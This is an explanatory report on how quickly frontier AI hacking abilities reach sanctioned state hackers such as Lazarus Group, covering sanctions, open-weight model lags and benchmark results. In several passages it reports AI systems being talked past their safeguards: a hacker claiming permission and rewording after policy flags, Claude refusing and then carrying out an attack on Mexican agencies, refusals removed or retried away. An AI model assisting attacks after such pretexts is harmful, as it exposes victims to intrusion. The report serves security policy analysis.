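# How long it takes frontier AI capabilities to reach sanctioned state hackers

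## What the lag is, and who the sanctioned hackers are

The diffusion lag for AI hacking capability is the time from when a leading AI laboratory first has a model with a given hacking ability to when state hackers under economic sanctions, such as North Korea's Lazarus Group, use an equal ability in a real attack. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now find flaws in software and write exploits, which are code that uses a flaw to crash or take over a machine. "Frontier" models are the most capable in existence at a given date, including those the public cannot use. The length of the lag matters most to defenders because, while it lasts, software makers can use the strongest models to find and repair flaws before these attackers can find them the same way.

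Who can get a model depends largely on how its developer distributes it. The leading American laboratories keep their best models closed, which means customers send requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can screen the traffic and turn people away. Other developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with enough computing power can run these open-weight models privately and alter them.

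### The groups and the sanctions

In this report, "sanctioned" hackers are those on whom a foreign government has imposed economic penalties. The word can also mean "approved by a government", but that would describe every state hacker. In the U.S., the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) is mainly responsible for imposing these penalties. It is part of the Treasury and keeps a public list of people and organisations with whom Americans may not do business.

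North Korea's groups are the clearest case of sanctioned state hackers. On 13 September 2019 the U.S. Treasury identified Lazarus Group, Bluenoroff and Andariel as agencies or controlled entities of the North Korean government, because the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's main intelligence agency, controls all three (*Treasury Sanctions Individuals Laundering Cryptocurrency for Lazarus Group*). Bluenoroff and Andariel are sub-groups of Lazarus Group, so "Lazarus" in news reports can mean any of them (European Sanctions, *OFAC sanctions 3 North Korean state-sponsored cyber groups*, 2019). Much of their work is theft. In 2018 Lazarus Group stole about $250 million in cryptocurrency from a single exchange, and the Treasury says such revenue pays for missile and nuclear programmes.

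The U.S. Treasury sanctioned a fourth North Korean group, Kimsuky, on 30 November 2023 (*Treasury Targets DPRK's International Agents and Illicit Cyber Intrusion Group*, 2023). Kimsuky is better known for espionage. According to The Record's *US sanctions North Korean 'Kimsuky' hackers after surveillance satellite launch*, the U.S. acted with Australia, Japan and South Korea and accused the group of gathering intelligence for the North Korean state.

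The list also includes hackers from other countries. The Treasury sanctioned the Iranian group APT39 and its front company, Rana Intelligence Computing, in September 2020. On 7 December 2023, the U.S. and the UK sanctioned members of a hacking group sponsored by Russian state intelligence (U.S. Treasury, *United States and the United Kingdom Sanction Members...*, 2023). On 25 March 2024, the two governments sanctioned a Wuhan technology company and two Chinese men with ties to the group APT31 (Willkie, *U.S. and UK authorities impose joint sanctions on Chinese state-sponsored cyber group*, 2024).

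The sanctioned Chinese hackers are mostly private contractors. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker...* lists several: Sichuan Silence, sanctioned on 10 December 2024 for breaking into firewalls; Integrity Technology Group, on 3 January 2025 for its part in the Flax Typhoon intrusions; and Sichuan Juxinhe, on 17 January 2025 for its role in Salt Typhoon, a long spying campaign against telephone companies. The same day, the Treasury also sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a hacker involved in a breach of its own network.

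Many state hackers are under no sanctions, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with what they have done. In December 2025 the U.S. halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon to avoid upsetting a trade truce, according to Reuters' *US halted plans to sanction Chinese spy agency to maintain trade truce*, which cites the Financial Times. That left a contractor in Sichuan under sanctions but not the ministry. An estimate of the lag for Lazarus Group therefore does not apply to state hackers in general, or even to every sanctioned Chinese group, since China has strong AI laboratories of its own.

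Once a party is listed, anyone in the U.S. who holds its property must block and report it, and the Treasury's rules generally forbid Americans to deal with that party at all. The block extends to any company in which listed parties together own 50 percent or more. OFAC can fine a firm that breaks the rules unknowingly, which gives American companies a strong reason to check their customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cannot lawfully sell Andariel a subscription, and Nvidia cannot sell it the processors that run large models. Export controls, a separate body of law, also restrict the sale of advanced chips to North Korea and China.

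These restrictions block ordinary purchases, but they don't physically stop hackers from using free downloads, false identities, intermediaries or theft. North Korea has long used the last three. On 8 July 2025, OFAC blocked the property of Song Kum Hyok, a North Korean with an address in the Chinese province of Jilin (OFAC, 2025). The U.S. government alleges that Song, a member of Andariel, used Americans' names, addresses and Social Security numbers to create false identities for foreign IT workers seeking remote jobs at U.S. companies (The Hacker News, 2025). The U.S. Treasury has also targeted the North Korean firm Amnokgang, which manages IT workers abroad and buys and sells military and commercial technology through its overseas networks.

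Those cases involve jobs and goods, not AI subscriptions. But a network that can get a fictitious American hired can probably also sign one up for a web service, and North Korean IT workers have used ChatGPT and Gemini, as CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes. Open-weight models are even easier to obtain, because a free download involves no sale that a compliance department could refuse, though the hackers would still need hardware to run them.

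### Four dates

Four events mark out the lag. The table gives each a letter and a date; the dates are invented.

| | Event | Invented date |
|---|---|---|
| A | A capability first exists in a frontier model | 1 March 2030 |
| B | The hackers can first obtain its equal | 1 November 2030 |
| C | The hackers first use it in a real operation | 1 January 2031 |
| D | Someone publicly reports that use and names the group | 1 June 2031 |

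The availability lag is the time from A to B, eight months in the example. The adoption lag is the time from B to C, here two months, in which the hackers have to notice the new tool, learn it and fit it into their work. The total lag is therefore ten months. The reporting delay is the five months from C to D. It isn't part of the lag, but most attempts to measure the lag end up including it.

The hackers may be able to get the same capability through an open-weight model, stolen weights, or illicit access to a closed model. Date B is the earliest date on which any of these routes works. If one route takes two years and another takes six months, the availability lag is six months. Even a good measurement of a single route, such as how far open-weight models trail closed ones, therefore gives only an upper limit on the availability lag.

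Outsiders usually see only D clearly. Someone who treats the first public report as the first use would put the lag in the example at fifteen months, 50% longer than the true lag. The opposite mistake is easier to make. Someone searching the public record in April 2031, three months after the hackers' first attack with the capability, would find nothing and might conclude that the hackers did not yet have it.

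Nobody knows how long the reporting delay usually is, because undiscovered attacks are missing from the data. AI may lengthen it. Analysts often identify a group by its coding habits or its mistakes in English, and CSIS points out that AI tools can remove both. Official action was already slow. Song allegedly used stolen identities in 2022 and 2023, and OFAC did not list him until mid-2025.

### Claude Mythos Preview

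Most of the 2026 discussion centers on the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that the American laboratory Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Most were zero-days, flaws that an attacker can exploit before the software's maker has a fix. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

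The bigger change was in turning flaws into working attacks. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked models to write exploits for flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The test was easier than a real attack. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it left out the browser's sandbox, which keeps a hijacked page away from the rest of the computer, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws. But Opus 4.6 took the same test, so the missing sandbox does not explain the improvement. Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

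The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. One simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the institute says it cannot tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, built around industrial control equipment.

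Epoch AI, a research group, looked at the public evidence and found a major advance in writing exploits but a less clear practical gain in finding flaws. "The equal of Mythos Preview" could mean its equal at finding flaws, at exploiting them or at carrying an attack through a whole network, and the lag might be different for each.

Anthropic kept the model from general release because of these abilities, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names exploit-writing as one of the main reasons. To give defenders time to fix flaws, Anthropic gave access, for security work only, to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. At the announcement, more than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed.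 Carlini and colleagues expected that models like it would favour defenders in the long run but could favour attackers at first.

Anthropic reportedly did not train the model specifically to hack. The skill came with general improvement in coding, reasoning and working independently. This matters for how long such an advantage can last because, if so, any laboratory whose models get good enough at those things should expect them to gain hacking ability too, including laboratories that publish their models' weights.

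### Which day to count from

Mythos Preview has at least three candidates for date A. Anthropic first made an early version available to its own staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review. The restricted release came six weeks later, on 7 April. Nine weeks after that, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public.

A forecast from spring 2026 illustrates the effect of this choice. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones and so forecast that adversaries would reach the level of Mythos Preview by November 2026. Suppose they reached it on 7 November.

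| Counting from | Date | Availability lag |
|---|---|---|
| First internal use | 24 February 2026 | about 8½ months |
| Restricted release | 7 April 2026 | 7 months |
| Public release | 9 June 2026 | about 5 months |

The hackers' date is the same in every row, so the difference of three and a half months comes only from the choice of starting point. Two people who quote "five months" and "eight months" may therefore agree about everything that happened and be counting from different dates.

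The start of internal use is the best match for "first exists", though it is still a little late, since the model must have had the abilities before Anthropic let its staff use it. It is also the right starting point for theft, because a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist. For distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, the lag can hardly begin before outsiders have access. A software maker measuring its head start should count from the day it got the model, which for many of the Glasswing partners was several weeks before 7 April.

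The June date is the weakest of the three, because the public did not get the hacking ability with the model. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the restricted version for security partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that separate programs called classifiers detected requests about cyberattacks and passed them to a less capable model. Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to both models following a U.S. export control directive, and by October it was offering newer Mythos models to vetted security professionals. Before the launch, outside testers had found no general way around the classifiers, although the AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief trial. The launch date, 9 June, would count as date B only if a hacker with a false identity and an ordinary Fable 5 account had found a way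 around them.

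## Three answers to how long the lag is

Most people who have estimated the lag give one of three answers. Some put it at a few months, because open-weight models take about that long to catch up with closed ones. Others think that doing damage takes much more than having a strong model, so the harm will come slowly or stay modest. A third group thinks a determined state may hardly have to wait, since it can steal a model or misuse one on the developer's own servers.

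These camps disagree less than they seem to, because they are partly talking about different things. "A few months" is usually an estimate of the availability lag. The sceptics mean the adoption lag, or the damage that follows once hackers are using the tool, which isn't part of the lag.

### A few months, because open-weight models catch up

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a mid-2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the gap between open and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It calls this gap a "preparation time", when defenders who have the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

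The months of lag matter because nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights. The developer can no longer ban accounts, improve its filters or withdraw the model, and users can train the refusals out. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

Tom Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a column for the national security site Lawfare, argues that governments have already lost control of access, and calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He says ordinary hacking no longer needs a frontier model, and that policymakers should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He wants governments to spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on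 securing their own systems and those of companies.

Uren is more cautious about the present. He doesn't think attackers can yet leave an open-weight model to run a whole campaign unsupervised, but he thinks these models make experts faster, which is still dangerous if the experts work for Lazarus Group. His main example, an outside evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi 2.5, is weak. Kimi did well on structured security tasks but was worse than the American models at finding and exploiting flaws, the skills that set Mythos Preview apart.

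Stronger evidence came in June, when the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it on a par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security writer Joshua Saxe argues that attackers could use a model like this to look for zero-days in private, and that the debate should move beyond denying them access.

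AISI had warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By 30 September, Anthropic was claiming that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, had hacking abilities in the same class as Mythos (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). That was less than six months after Mythos Preview was announced, and earlier than the November date that the think tank IAPS had forecast. Readers might discount Anthropic's claim because it competes with Z.ai, but Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and prominent defender of open models, also thinks that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold.

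So for this one model, the people who said "a few months" were right about availability. Their estimate doesn't include the time hackers need to put a model to work, which AISI did not try to measure. There are signs that this time can be short. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) cites the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which observed Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attack volume after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and malware writing.

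### What the Five Eyes agencies meant by "months"

On 22 June 2026 the cyber security chiefs of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published a joint warning, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). One line, "The timeline is not years, it is months," sounds like an official estimate of the lag.

In the sentence just before it, the agencies say they expect frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and to transform both attack and defence. "Months" is therefore how soon they think frontier AI will change both. They were not estimating how far open-weight models trail closed ones, or when any state's hackers will have a model as capable as Mythos Preview. The agencies name no AI model, hostile country or hacking group, and never mention open weights. Near the end they use "months, not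 years" again, this time for how quickly assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date.

Journalists read more into it. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reported that the agencies thought models able to wreak havoc were "months away" from public release. Uren took them to believe that nobody can now keep such abilities from malicious actors. Both could be right about what the officials privately think, but the officials wrote neither. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the U.S. House Homeland Security Committee, responded that China was "months, if not now weeks" from matching American frontier AI. That claim is about China's laboratories, and a North Korean group would benefit only if those laboratories published their models or somebody passed them on.

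The agencies say that adversaries already use AI to move faster, and that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation is shrinking. Their main advice is therefore to install fixes sooner, take unnecessary systems off the internet, and assume that some attacks will succeed.

### Having a model is not the same as using it

In the week that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Lambert answered those who wanted to restrict open models in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects. He wrote that an attacker needs more than the weights. They also need enough computing power and a harness, the software that gives a model tools and lets it act on what it finds. He guessed that a model the size of Mythos would need around 100 of Nvidia's H100 processors, at about $10,000 a day. Far fewer people can get those processors than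 can download the weights. He also recalled similar alarms over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, both of which had passed. He called the delay of 6 to 18 months before open models reproduce a closed model's abilities "a total blessing".

This argument applies well to teenagers but less well to Lazarus Group. At $10,000 a day, the model would cost less than $4 million a year, and the group took about $250 million from a single exchange in 2018. Under sanctions, getting the processors would be harder than paying for them, though hackers who already use front companies could try to buy them that way. Smaller models are far cheaper. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, at advertised prices. By October, companies were also selling access to open models with the refusals already removed, which Lambert (2026) discussed with his colleague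 Florian Brand in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*. Hackers don't need a big laboratory's secret harness either. According to Lee, those who attacked Taiwan's government in July 2026 built theirs from two open-source frameworks.

James Lewis, in an article for the think tank CEPA, has a different reason to doubt that Mythos changes much for states. He thinks the leading powers have probably had similar abilities for years, at a higher price, because they employ thousands of hackers to do by hand what the model does by machine. He divides attackers into three classes:

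- The leading cyber powers are Russia, China, the US, the UK, Israel "and a few others". They already succeed so often that a better tool mostly saves them money.
- Advanced criminals, mainly Russian-speaking ransomware gangs, have enough skill already. Mythos would lower their costs and let them attack more targets, and Lewis worries most about banks.
- Everyone else includes countries without dedicated hacking units and criminals without resources. Lewis expects this class to gain the most.

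He expects a surge in crime that will be expensive but not an existential threat. He thinks major powers will keep holding back from attacks that might escalate outside a war.

If Lewis is right, the length of the lag matters little for Russia or China, because their hackers had comparable capabilities before the model existed. He doesn't name North Korea. Its dedicated hacking units keep it out of his bottom class, but it's unclear whether he counts it among the "few others" at the top. The restraint he describes may not apply to a government whose hackers steal to fund weapons programmes.

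The think tank CSIS published a similar argument by Jiwon Lim, who wrote that AI had only refined abilities that Russia and China already had. Her best example is LAMEHUG, malware from the Russian group Fancy Bear that uses AI to gather information inside a victim's network. The security firm CrowdStrike found that AI had not made it meaningfully more effective or sophisticated. Most criminals' AI-written malware was worse, and some of it had encryption that didn't work. But Lim also cites CrowdStrike's view that mid-level attackers, including North Korea, are "highly likely to benefit the most". They know enough to check a model's work but have lacked the people to operate at scale.

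Past exploitation rates also give the sceptics some support. Attackers have exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered flaws, according to Just Security, an online forum on security policy. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers could already find many of the bugs that Mythos finds. Finding many more flaws therefore doesn't have to lead to many more attacks. But exploiting flaws used to take scarce experts a long time, and Mythos Preview does that work much better than earlier models, so the old percentage may be a poor guide.

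In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) agrees with parts of both positions. He writes that open models are only a few months behind, but that attackers have been slow to change. AI that can write convincing scam messages has been around for years, he notes, and hasn't revolutionised attackers' operations. Skilled teams can already break into almost any organisation by traditional means, so they have little reason to hurry. Defenders are losing, which gives them a reason to adopt AI quickly, and they outnumber the attackers and own far more computing power.

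#### Lambert's claim that the world would have been "fine"

In the autumn Lambert went beyond his April argument. The weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". In his view there would have been more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk.

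Lambert was answering two warnings in particular. In the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic wrote that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Three days later Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile state hackers got hold of the model. Lambert read such warnings as a testable prediction that open-weight models would soon do serious harm of a kind not seen before AI.

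After a run of critical flaws in widely used software, which some people called "Black October", Lambert published a partial retreat on 30 October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) "largely" stands by the claim but is "nervous about it", and notes that he is no expert on cyber security. He expects that the software industry will have to make an expensive change under pressure, and he no longer thinks "fine" was quite the right word for that. He also gives more credit to those in the AI safety community who had talked about a new era of instability rather than catastrophe.

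Lambert still argues that harm takes several steps. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox. Lambert accepts that this could have serious consequences, but an attacker would still have to plant the page where victims would find it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agreed that there had been no major damage so far, mostly because security researchers were behind the important break-ins, but he called this "borrowed time" in *AI #192* (2026).

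A month without a catastrophe counts against the strongest warnings, since a collapse of essential services would be hard to miss. But it is very weak evidence about whether North Korea's hackers were using GLM-5.3. They might not have started, or might have started without being caught. Lewis thinks states that find new flaws will first use them to plant hidden code for later, so even if the hackers had started, there might be no visible damage at first. Lee adds that Chinese AI companies, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, don't report criminal use of their models, so one of the usual sources of early warning is missing.

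### Close to zero for a determined state

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview in the last week of February 2026, six weeks before the public knew it existed. If a spy had copied the weights that week, the availability lag for the spy's government would have been a matter of days. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the worry is that the safeguards against such a theft are too weak.

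The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* argues that as the American lead shrinks, the laboratories' unreleased models become more attractive to China, which could use them to improve its military and its hacking. RAND, a research organisation, ranks the protection of model weights on five levels. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the laboratories' security, told the Financial Times that Anthropic and OpenAI had not fully reached the third level, which is "well below" what they would need against a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the companies to do more. Neither Rosen nor Neuberger puts a figure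 on the lag, but if a state can take the newest weights whenever it chooses, the time open-weight models need to catch up gives no protection against that state.

Hackers can also use closed models without stealing them. Uren describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed models. He wasn't very good at it, and researchers identified him because he had edited his résumé on the server he was attacking from. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded his request and carried on. Uren says this is because legitimate testing and crime look the same unless the user's intent is known. CSIS describes a hacker who broke into nine Mexican government agencies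 with Claude and ChatGPT. Claude refused at first but was carrying out the attack 40 minutes later.

If a lone amateur can do this, a state with a supply of false identities presumably can too. The availability lag for any closed model that the public can use might then be as short as the time it takes to open an account and find a convincing story.

Mythos Preview wasn't open to the public, though. Fable 5 was, but Anthropic screened it for hacking requests. A hacker would have had to get past those filters or into a partner's account. The White House reportedly suspected in June that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) relied on one unnamed source, and Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) noted that the evidence was unclear. Amazon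 had also found a way around Fable 5's filters. According to CyberScoop, older Claude models and open Chinese ones could already do what Amazon described, so getting past the filters may not have given anyone capabilities equal to those of Mythos.

Saxe also objects that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models because dedicated teams will watch and block them. This is persuasive for a long campaign but less so for a short task, such as finding one flaw. The case for theft also applies much more to China than to North Korea. If China stole a model's weights, the lag for North Korea's Lazarus Group would shorten only if someone shared them, and a government that has stolen a rival's best model has good reasons to keep it to itself.

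### What the disagreement turns on

The answer of a few months depends more than the others on how far open-weight models trail the frontier. AISI found that gap narrowing. Lambert expected the best open models to fall further behind in general ability, although he thought they could stay close in coding, where public data is plentiful. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the advanced chips and the data to compete at the frontier. If he is right, GLM-5.3 may be a high point, and hackers would then need stolen or illicit access to stay a few months behind.

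If Chinese models are good mainly because of distillation, meaning that their developers train them on the answers of American models, then stricter control of accounts by American laboratories would lengthen the lag for everyone downstream, including North Korea. Graphistry's researchers suspected that GLM-5.2 was an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, Axios reported, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doesn't think distillation accounts for the performance of Kimi K3, a more recent Chinese model, and the writers at Lawfare also doubt that it is the full explanation. Ball's opinion carries some extra weight because blaming distillation would suit his employer.

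A single leak can cut the availability lag to nearly nothing for one model and leave it unchanged for the next. In its work on securing model weights, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of one of the strongest models of its day, and possibly a second. With so few cases, the record is consistent with a leak every year or one every ten years. The effect of a leak also depends on who receives the weights. Weights leaked to the whole internet are available in Pyongyang the same day, while weights quietly stolen by another government may never get there.

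The two sides interpret the same facts about adoption differently. Saxe thinks the limited change in how attackers work suggests that skilled groups feel no urgency to adopt new models. TeamT5's account of Chinese groups and their open models suggests that some do. North Korea's hackers may be quicker than either, because they steal for money and profit immediately from each successful theft. Confirming when one of these groups first used a Mythos-class model would do more to settle the question than another benchmark.

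Finally, people disagree about whether earlier leaks of hacking tools are a fair guide. The most famous is EternalBlue, an NSA exploit that became public in April 2017. A month later it was used in WannaCry, an attack that the U.S. government blamed on North Korea. Someone who expects fast adoption can cite that short gap. A sceptic can reply that EternalBlue was a ready-made exploit for one known flaw, while a model needs hardware, a harness and an operator who knows what to ask for. The comparison could also mislead in the other direction, because a model can help its user learn to use it and, unlike a single exploit, can keep looking for new flaws after software makers have fixed the old ones.

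## How far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking

Open weights are the easiest route for researchers to measure, because they can download the same files the hackers can. In mid-2026, most measurements put the hacking gap at four to seven months. This is how long before an open model's release closed models first had the same ability. Defenders usually want to know how long open models will take to match the newest closed model, which can be much longer.

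### How a score becomes a number of months

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines an open-weight model's gap on a test as the time between its release and the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks of general ability. The closed model GPT-5.4 had reached that score earlier, which made the gap 3.4 months. This gap doesn't predict when an open model will reach 60, which Claude Fable 5 had already scored.

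The size of the gap also depends on the date it is measured. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. On a related index, the model matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which had been released 64 days earlier. No open model had done better by 3 December, so *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the gap at 93 days. Both figures are right, but the 64-day figure shows how soon hackers can get a given ability, because a group that downloaded the model on 4 November had it from then on.

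In Raschka's list of earlier releases, the gap was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. The strongest American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, hackers would still have American open models, which are about three months behind the Chinese ones.

There is a second way to get a number of months, which is to divide the score gap by the speed of the frontier:

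*gap in months = 12 × score gap ÷ points the frontier gains in a year*

From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models scored on average 8 points below the best closed ones on Epoch AI's general index, and Epoch AI estimated the lag at four months. In October 2025 it had estimated three months and around 7 points. But the frontier has gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate, gaining 8 points takes almost seven months.

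The frontier's unusually fast progress in those months explains part of the discrepancy. The top score rose 6.6 points in the 133 days between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. At that rate, 18 points a year, a gain of 8 points takes a little over five months. The rest of the discrepancy probably comes from a lenient definition of catching up. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch AI re-estimates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts the open model as level if it beats the closed one in as few as 5 percent of the resamples. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher, the lag becomes six months. Six months seems the better figure here, since the possibility that an open model is as good is weak grounds for saying that hackers have an equal one.

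The choice of test affects the estimated lag at least as much as the arithmetic does. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. It was seven months behind on Epoch AI's scores, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed GLM-5.2's level on 18 November 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the U.S. government's counterpart to the UK's AISI, gives a lag of about six months in general ability, with GPT-5.2 as the nearest match.

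A finer method sets marks along a single test, for instance at every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each mark. Where only closed models have passed a mark, the gap is still growing, and an average that leaves out these marks covers only the gaps that open models have closed.

### What the hacking tests found

AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months comes from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as exploiting a flaw, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. A technical person with little security experience could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 call for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt.

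On these tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February 2026, at every level of difficulty. That four-month gap is the low end of the "4 to 7 months" range. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from April, was about as good as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The matches didn't change when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed twenty times as many tokens.

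The 7-month figure comes from "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI had also used to test Mythos Preview. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore reflects one model's results on two kinds of work, not a margin of error.

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the headline suggests. On the simulated network, it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and behind the frontier in hacking even when new. It therefore trailed the frontier by more than seven months on that test.

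AISI has far fewer simulations than short tasks, so it treats the network simulation as weaker evidence. It also can't tell why a model gets stuck. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, perhaps because it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long job. An experienced Lazarus Group operator can keep a model on track, so if that is all GLM-5.2 needed, the four-month figure is the better guide. If the model couldn't do the step at all, the operator would have to do it.

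Open models were also much cheaper to run at advertised prices:

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One full-length network run | about $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2), $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| A short task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| The same, for the other pair | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

One Opus run costs as much as about 70 runs of V4-Pro. Repeated runs are little use if a model always gets stuck in the same place, but they help with jobs such as searching many programs for flaws, where one success in fifty may be enough.

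CAISI reached nearly the same result with different tests. Its method comes from the statistics of school exams, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half. CAISI estimates all the abilities (θ) and difficulties (δ) together from the full table of results, then plots ability on a scale where a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher would solve it ten times out of eleven. On this scale, GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

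Against the strongest closed models of its own day, GLM-5.2 was well behind:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (writing exploits) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive (security puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

In ExploitBench, a model tries to build the most powerful exploit it can from each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The score counts partial progress, from reaching the faulty code up to running the attacker's own program. In CTF-Archive, a set of puzzles from an Arizona State University training site, the model has to break into a small system to retrieve a hidden text. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on the puzzles but clearly lost to it on the exploits, so it isn't obvious which closed model open ones should be compared with.

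CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking (four months behind) than in general ability (six). In September 2025 it had found the reverse for DeepSeek V3.1, whose largest gaps with the best American models were in hacking and software engineering. GLM-5.2 comes from a different company, Z.ai, which may partly explain the reversal. Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) reports a CAISI result from May that put DeepSeek's next generation still about eight months behind across hacking, coding, science and mathematics together. AISI had put the same model five months behind on short hacking tasks.

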